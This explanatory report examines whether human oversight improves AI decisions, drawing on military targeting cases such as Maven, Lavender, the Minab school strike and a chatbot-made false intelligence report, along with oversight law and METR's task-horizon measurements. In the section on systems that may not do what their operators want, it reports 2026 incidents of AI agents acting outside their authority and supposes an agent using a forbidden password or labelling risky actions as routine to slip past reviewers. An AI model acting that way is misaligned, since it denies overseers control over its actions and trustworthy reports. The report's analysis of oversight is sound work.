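When the target is fixed, such as a building, a short human check can delay a strike with little effect on the outcome. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 550 miles per hour, so it takes about 55 minutes to travel 500 miles. A ten-minute check before launch delays the explosion by ten minutes, but the building stays in the same place. Planners can avoid even that delay by checking the target the day before.

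A campaign may gain from hitting many targets before the enemy can hide or move. To move that fast, a military needs many reviewers working at once, or checks that finish before the campaign begins, rather than individuals who decide in seconds.

Speed is also useful only if it helps achieve the war's aims. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets within a day. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. This suggests that by July the United States didn't need to choose targets faster, though it doesn't prove that speed was useless, because nobody can say how a slower campaign would have ended.

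The Cipher Brief's piece also argues that the AI saves little time if a reviewer repeats its work, but that the reviewer otherwise seems to serve little purpose. A reviewer can sometimes help without repeating the whole analysis, for example by looking up one fact that the AI didn't have, such as whether a building is now a school. The piece acknowledges that reviewers still catch some errors that AI systems are bad at recognising.

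### Tests of AI planning

Planning is easier to test than combat because officers can work on simulated problems. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which people and software proposed ways to respond to events in a simulated battle. The Air Force's summary of one experiment gave these results:

| Planner | Time | Viable plans |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
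| Software | Up to 90% less | 97% for the best program |

After an earlier experiment in the series, Robert Claude, a general involved in the work, said AI had produced more plans in less time but that some of them would not have worked.

The comparison has several weaknesses. It sets the best program against people in general, and the Air Force published the results of its own project. "Viable" means only that a plan could be carried out, not that it would win or spare civilians. The figures also don't measure what an officer would add by choosing among the software's plans. If 97% of the plans are viable, checking them for viability would rarely find a fault, but an officer might still be useful for picking the one most likely to succeed.

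AI has done less well at recognising objects. The Pentagon's main AI targeting system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports to suggest targets. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

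These figures don't cover analysts working with Maven, and the system has changed since 2024. They do show that the military had a reason other than accuracy for adopting it. A 2024 report from CSET found that an army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This greatly increases output per person, but it leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

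### How much time each target gets

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said that AI reduced work that took hours or days to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision (Harding (2026), *AI at war in Iran*). However, that person's ability to catch a mistake depends partly on how long they have to decide.

If one reviewer had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, they would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten reviewers could spend about 14 minutes on each. To give every target a full hour, the military would need 42 reviewers working 12 hours a day for two days. That is a small number of people for a major air campaign, so a shortage of review time would be the result of a staffing decision.

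Ukraine's Avengers system, which searches drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. That is about one every 50 seconds, day and night. Officials say people still confirm the targets.

These averages assume that people review targets at the same pace as the attacks. For a building that has been on a list for years, reviewers could have started much earlier. The averages are most worrying for targets AI finds during the fighting, because nobody has reviewed those before. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

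### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 people. They said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male. Keating's (2026) commentary, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, summarises the magazine's findings that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

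If that error rate held for the whole list, Lavender marked about 3,700 people wrongly. Checking all 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. But more time wouldn't have helped much if officers only confirmed the target's sex. They could catch a militant's wife using his phone that way, but not a male civilian with the same name as a militant.

The 10% also leaves out much of the harm, because it covers only people whom the system wrongly marked as militants. An attack on a correctly identified militant at home could also kill his family and neighbours. The officers told *+972* that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People set that limit, and a perfectly accurate AI would not have changed it.

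Israel's military disputed the report, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists, Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and analysts had to examine each target independently. No outside investigator has published the records that could settle the dispute.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 Iran war, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 people were killed, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

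The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Military Times, the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

American intelligence had a chance to correct the site's entry in the official target database years before the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. But the analyst's tool was not connected to the database, so commanders never received the note. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

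Former military officials gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the base was probably on a list the US had built over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Those reviewers had only the outdated information, so they had little reason to doubt it. Comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

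If this account is right, people had ample time to prevent the strike but lacked current information. Ten reviewers looking at the same old photograph still have only one piece of evidence. In the terms of Amin and colleagues' model, the information these people had overlapped almost completely with the database they were supposed to check.

AI's role remains unclear. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, but this doesn't establish that either selected the school. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had a role. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings at the end of November. O'Connor also cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance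 on AI.

Commentators disagree about whether AI mattered if it didn't choose the target. Defense One (2026) argues that the strike shows Maven moving the process faster than people can check its steps. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026), a legal commentary, argues that AI may have amplified an existing intelligence failure without creating it. The error was years old, which suggests that speed didn't originally cause it. But old errors do more damage when a military attacks 1,000 targets in a day than when it attacks 20, because it hits more wrongly listed targets before anyone learns from the first mistake.

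Human targeting has also failed with no reported AI involvement. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a US strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The Pentagon started a programme in 2022 to reduce such mistakes, partly by mapping where civilians were in real time, but ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. By ending the programme, the Pentagon removed some of the people and procedures best placed to supply new information.

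Keating relays a Bloomberg report that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. Some targeting experts also want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. Either change could help more than approval from another person who relies on the same database, because it could bring in new evidence. But nobody has published a test of the upgrade. An opinion piece, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), criticizes the Pentagon for still having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after serious civilian harm.

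### The false report about a Chinese ship

People both spread and caught an AI error during the same war. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, after an intelligence report said the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

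Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence in CNN's account:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined this with public sources and secret intercepts, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
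4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

The analyst was a human in the loop but passed the mistake on. The second use of AI made the mistake harder to spot, because a chatbot's finding now looked like any other official report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment without being able to see its sources.

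The officials who stopped the operation succeeded because they looked into the evidence behind the report and had time to do so. A ship takes hours or days to cross the region, so waiting for a second check would have done little harm even if the report had been true. A rule requiring that check before aircraft took off would have reduced the danger further.

The story rests on four anonymous sources. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to the sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. We can't tell whether AI has made intelligence reports worse overall, because we don't know how many AI-assisted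 reports were correct or how often analysts make such errors without AI.

### A soldier's case for human judgement

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an opinion piece for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ray Ramos (2026) draws on a mistake he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. During a battle in the mountains in August 2009, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was approaching. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two American soldiers.

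Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the final decision in close combat. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge such scenes from behaviour and context while the enemy tries to mislead them. He thinks that more data and computing power won't give a machine that kind of judgement.

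His own case doesn't support this well, since an experienced commander with several sources of information still made the wrong decision. It shows that the task is difficult, but not that a person does it better than a machine. Matviyuk's experience with camouflaged targets in Ukraine lends some support to his broader point about deception. The claim that AI will always struggle with deception is a prediction that a test could prove wrong.

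Ramos makes an exception for places with few civilians and little clutter, such as high altitudes and the open ocean, where he thinks autonomous weapons may work. So he and the supporters of automatic interception agree more than their general positions suggest. But the 2003 Patriot shootings happened when the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, which suggests that how crowded a place is matters more than whether it is on land or in the air.

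Many people want someone to be answerable for a military decision, whether or not human involvement improves the result. Ramos accepted that responsibility when he told his commander at once that the decision had been his. People often express the same wish when they tell the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false missile warning in 1983.

### The comparison nobody has published

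No public trial appears to compare attacks with and without human approval on both military success and civilian harm. Armed forces release figures for hits or speed much more readily than figures for mistakes.

The closest substitutes compare periods with and without AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examines US strikes in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. It reports that civilian harm increased and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. But information about which strikes used the software is secret. The US government had also loosened its rules for attacks in Somalia earlier in 2017, so the increase could have happened without Maven.

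Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said the three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Detecting more vehicles helps only if someone can tell who is in them, and the commander had very little time to find out.

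Assigning real strikes at random to people or machines would be unethical, but a military could test both on several hundred past targets whose true nature it now knows, including some schools and clinics. It could give the targets to analysts alone, the AI alone, and analysts with the AI. It could also vary the time per target from one minute to one hour, and let some analysts search public sources while others saw only the official database. Comparing how many military targets each group missed and how many civilian sites it approved would show whether time, new information or the person's judgement makes the difference. The test would leave out stress and enemy deception, so its results would apply best to planned strikes.

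Override audits of real operations could also supply some evidence, if armed forces kept the necessary records. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards. In the opinion essay *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that commanders may judge an attack's effects through the same data systems that guided it. A system that mistook a school for a barracks could then record the school's destruction as a success.

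The US military may lack even basic records of AI's role in its strikes. According to Airwars, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify them. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner for limits on autonomous weapons, reports that when asked about civilian deaths from strikes in Iraq that year, the Pentagon replied that it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part. If that is true, nobody can go back and count the AI mistakes that people corrected.

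## Why keep a person whose input lowers measured performance?

A person who makes a system slightly less accurate can still be worth keeping. They may prevent a rare disaster, take responsibility for decisions and hear appeals against them, protect goals that accuracy doesn't measure, or stop the system if it starts doing something its operators don't want. A person who is good at one of these jobs may be useless at another.

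### Rare disasters

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant, and a supervisor's unnecessary interventions add 200 small errors a year, each costing $1,000. Without the supervisor, the plant has a 0.1% chance each year of an explosion that would cost $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. A supervisor who halves the chance of an explosion saves $500,000 a year on average, more than the $200,000 that the small errors cost.

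The answer depends on how many explosions the supervisor would prevent:

| Share of explosions prevented | Expected saving per year | Cost of small errors | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 200 | +300 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 200 | −100 |

Even the best result leaves only $300,000 a year for wages, which wouldn't pay for many people to watch a plant day and night.

The plant's records can't show which row applies. The plant would have one explosion every 1,000 years on average, so ten years of records would almost certainly show 2,000 small errors and no explosion. Managers who looked only at those records would remove the supervisor even if the supervisor was worth keeping. Simulated emergencies are more informative. In 20 of them, a supervisor who prevents half of all explosions would succeed about ten times, and one who prevents a tenth would succeed about twice.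 But people in a simulator expect an emergency, so they may do better there than on a quiet night at work.

The probability of a disaster is also usually a guess. If the true chance of an explosion is 0.01% a year, halving it saves only 50. The supervisor might also cause an explosion. If one in about 670,000 of the extra errors did, the added expected cost of 300 a year would cancel the net gain.

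An organisation should also compare the supervisor with other safeguards. If an automatic shutdown would prevent 90% of explosions, a supervisor who halved the remaining risk would save 50 a year. Narrowing the supervisor's job can also change the answer. Suppose the supervisor may intervene only when an explosion is possible, which reduces the extra errors from 200 a year to 10. Then even a supervisor who prevents a tenth of explosions would save 100 a year, which outweighs the 10 extra errors.

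Expected cost isn't the only reasonable standard. People buy house insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout, because they couldn't afford to lose the house. Likewise, a company that would go bankrupt after an explosion might pay 200 a year to avoid an expected loss of 100.

### What Petrov's decision proves

Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of a person who prevented a disaster by distrusting a machine. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

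Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He didn't have the authority to launch a counterattack, and the people who did might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported the warning as genuine.

Petrov's decision also doesn't show how often people judge such warnings correctly. Another officer might have reported an attack. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right that night, but would also have dismissed a real attack. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* also had to judge a possible threat within minutes, and shot down an airliner. People retell Petrov's story partly because it ended well, so we can't use it to estimate what share of disasters a typical officer would prevent.

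The satellite system was also new and unreliable, and Petrov had useful evidence from outside it, so this was not a case of a person making an accurate system slightly worse. His case supports giving a person independent evidence and permission to disbelieve the machine more than it supports adding a person to every system.

### Responsibility and the right to appeal

People often want someone to be answerable for an important decision, but that person doesn't have to make the decision. The head of a hospital can answer for a system that reads scans if she chose it, can see its results and can withdraw it. Someone who approves the system's reading of each scan without the time or authority to disagree has far less control over the results.

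The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this second position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed that job around supervising a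 self-driving car, which people are known to do badly.

Elish's objection is therefore a good reason to match responsibility to control. If a company names a supervisor as responsible, that supervisor needs enough time to judge, enough information to disagree and the power to stop the system. Otherwise, responsibility should fall on whoever chose the system and set its limits.

The right to contest a decision is a stronger argument for keeping people, partly because they need to review only the contested cases. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and wrongly refuses 250 of them. Of the claimants it refuses, 400 appeal, 150 of whom were wrongly refused. They send documents the AI never saw, so the reviewer corrects 120 of the 150 wrong refusals. The reviewer also reverses 25 of the 250 refusals that were correct. The appeals therefore produce a net gain of 95 correct decisions, although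 the same reviewer might have lowered accuracy by checking every claim without new evidence.

Appeals still miss some errors. In this example, 100 people the AI wrongly refused never appeal, and nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. An office that relied on appeals would also need to check a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people some rights of this kind. When an organisation makes certain important decisions about someone entirely by automated means, that person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

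### Goals that the measure leaves out

Suppose a city's AI plans bus routes to minimise passengers' average waiting time. It drops a little-used route that takes 40 people to a kidney clinic, and a planner puts the route back. Average waiting time rises by a few seconds, so the planner has lowered measured performance, but most people would say the bus service has improved.

This reason is easy to abuse, because anyone who lowers a system's measured performance can claim to be pursuing an unmeasured goal. For example, few people would accept that the less accurate bail judges, who gave more weight to factors such as race, were pursuing a goal that the algorithm didn't account for.

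An organisation can test the claim by asking people to record a reason for each override. If most of the planner's reasons concern access to medical care, the city can add a rule that every clinic must have a bus, and it then no longer needs the planner for that purpose. People remain useful for goals that are hard to write down or that change faster than anyone updates the system.

Restraint is one unmeasured goal in war. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that taking people out of decisions to kill makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war. A weapon's hit rate would not measure that effect. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), argued instead that automated targeting can let weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

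Both claims could be right. If automation halved the civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by half. Neither claim comes with evidence about how much automation changes the number of strikes, which is a reason to measure that number as well as accuracy.

### Systems that may not do what their operators want

The calculations so far assume that a system's mistakes are accidents. But a system might pursue something other than what its operators want, and then its past accuracy is a much weaker guide to its future behaviour. An AI bookkeeper could enter 9,999 invoices correctly and then use a password it was forbidden to use to finish the next one, and a test that scored only the invoices would still rate it as nearly perfect.

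In 2026 several AI companies reported that their agents had acted outside their authority, and some of the companies paused training or deployment. These incidents don't prove that the agents had lasting aims of their own, since an agent may break a rule simply because that is the quickest way to complete its task. Either way, good results on ordinary work don't show the operator what the agent will do when it finds a forbidden shortcut.

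Asking a person to approve every action is a weak defence because of approval fatigue. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and 20 of them are irreversible or reach outside the systems it is allowed to use. A reviewer working eight hours would have less than three seconds for each action, but 24 minutes for each if they reviewed only the 20 risky ones.

That arrangement needs a reliable way to identify the 20. If the agent labels its own actions, it may describe a risky one as routine, so separate software should do the sorting. People can also limit the damage in advance by deciding which accounts, tools and networks the agent can reach.

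The companies' pauses were a different kind of human oversight, in which people stopped whole programmes after the incidents instead of judging single actions. The incidents are a reason to keep people who can stop a system, but they don't show that a person approving each step would have prevented the harm.

This reason matters much less for a system that can't act. A program that reads a scan and returns a probability can be wrong, but it can't send messages or change its own permissions.

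### When an oversight rule protects a bad system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

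Suppose an agency wants to use a program that wrongly accuses one claimant in ten of fraud. The public might reject the program if no person reviewed its accusations, so the agency requires a caseworker to approve each one, and the program goes ahead. If the caseworker approves nearly all of them, the requirement has helped the agency introduce a bad program while protecting few people from it.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then let the public review its case. The proposal still allows human oversight, and a trial comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together could supply the evidence that it works.

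Practice can fall short of policy, as it has with the US military's AI guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although the guidelines encourage it. Four said that their projects' requirements didn't match the guidelines.

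The Pentagon division that helps staff follow the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but it had filled only three posts by February 2026. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines are also only a non-binding memo.

### Europe's rule for high-risk AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The overseers must be able to:

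- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

A human-on-the-loop system can meet this requirement without a person approving every decision, if the person watching it can understand and stop it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

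The Act partly addresses Elish's objection by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to give its overseers training, support and authority. It addresses Green's objection less well, because Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

None of this applies yet. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

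### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, a person doesn't have to control the weapon by hand or approve each attack. Human judgment can cover how, when, where and why to use the weapon. For example, a commander could decide that a weapon may attack radar stations in one area for two hours.

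The government has said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. This lets the same rule cover a missile defence system and a drone over a town, but it also makes it hard to tell when someone has broken the rule.

The directive relies heavily on checks before a weapon enters service. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. If a weapon changes how it operates, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

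A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text doesn't require one, and US policy doesn't prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Practice may be stricter. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, nothing suggests that the United States currently allows fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the Pentagon has never directly said that it doesn't.

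Some weapons have a human in the loop only because the military chooses to keep one. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. An armed force could drop that requirement without building a new drone.

The boundary between categories can also shift during an attack. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones to destroy a particular group of tanks. Twenty minutes later the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it isn't clear whether they are still attacking targets that a person selected, or whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

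The directive also covers only weapon systems, not every program that helps choose a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of a weapon system. That would extend the rules to many of the decisions where human review has recently failed.

### The revision that the president ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, reported that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, so nobody outside the government could say what had changed or whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" remained in the text. The law requires the defense secretary to notify Congress's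 defense committees of any change within 30 days, so they may learn of one before the public does.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets and did not announce the change. Bloomberg saw the text, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says the guidance envisions moving from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI does so while a person monitors it, and that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The guidance is describing the future in these passages, but the first shift it describes would still replace a human in the loop with a human on the loop.

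Some suppliers have tried to set their own limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what the magazine calls coercive action against it. A supplier's limit is a weaker safeguard than a law because it can disappear when the contract changes or the military switches suppliers.

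### Proposals in Congress and Britain

According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define those levels. Other provisions would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

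Copying the phrase into law would make it harder for a future defense secretary to delete, but wouldn't help anyone enforce it. The reporting duties could achieve more because they would produce records of what went wrong. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that Congress had not finalized the bill.

Britain uses a similar phrase, "appropriate human oversight", which The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes to a British defence policy of November 2024. The British debate is about whether a person must choose each target. The government's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It says this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand.

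A House of Lords committee said in December 2023 that humans should have control throughout a weapon's life, especially when it selects and attacks targets. A person who sets limits beforehand controls the type of target and the area, but may never see the particular vehicle or building the weapon attacks.

### United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. International humanitarian law, which also applies to autonomous weapons, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the Red Cross has warned that these duties are hard to meet with a weapon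 whose effects are difficult to predict. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

IANS reported that before the latest conference, the United States and Russia had forced negotiators to remove several safeguards from a proposed agreement. One would have required people to review targets that AI had selected. A 20-second check of each target might have met this requirement while preventing few mistakes.

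The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules soon, but arms-producing countries including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Delegates instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

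The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would not require a person to approve every attack. It could allow a system that automatically shoots down missiles while banning one that hunts for individual soldiers.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. Willing countries could write a stricter treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to join.

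## How fast and how widely is the change happening?

The length of the software tasks that AI systems can finish by themselves has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace may have increased since 2024. Organisations are handing work over to AI quickly in programming and in some armed forces, but slowly in most other fields.

Three things can change. An AI system can become good enough to do a task without a person, which makes the task human-optional. It can then outperform a person and AI working together, which puts it above the automation threshold. And organisations can stop involving people. Researchers regularly measure how much AI can do alone, and companies regularly publish figures on how people use it. Nobody regularly measures when AI overtakes the combination, because that takes a new experiment comparing people, AI and the two together for each task and each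 generation of AI.

The changes can also come in a different order, with companies removing people who still improve the results. In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, Nielsen (2025), a specialist in how people use software, imagines an AI that is 95% accurate instantly and 96% accurate with 30 minutes of paid human work per case. On 1,000 cases, people would spend 500 hours to get ten more answers right. Most companies would use the AI alone.

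### How long a task can AI finish alone?

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do many of its software tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

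*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about two hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours later that year. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

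In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, so the best models have reached the top of that range. They may still be improving as fast as before, but the pace can no longer be measured reliably this way.

METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any job for a day. The tasks are self-contained, so the horizon describes what a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours. An employee who already knew the project would be faster. Most of the tasks involve software. Real work is also messier than the tests, and agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

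### Why reliability matters

A system that fails half the time is human-optional only if its failures do little harm and are easy to notice. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many additional, very short tasks.

A hypothetical example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. Cutting the task to a fifth of its length has then raised the odds of success from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. If every further cut to a fifth also multiplies the odds by four, the horizons are:

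| Success rate the job requires | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If so, the 99% horizon would have to double nearly eight times before this agent's successors could do ten-hour tasks with 99% reliability. That would take about four and a half years at seven months per doubling, or two and a half years at four months. So an AI can become impressive at a task years before human involvement in that task becomes optional.

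Small improvements in reliability matter most when a task has many steps. If one failed step ruins the result, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time completes the task 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 98% of the time. This improvement may look minor in a test of single steps, where it is only 0.9 percentage points.

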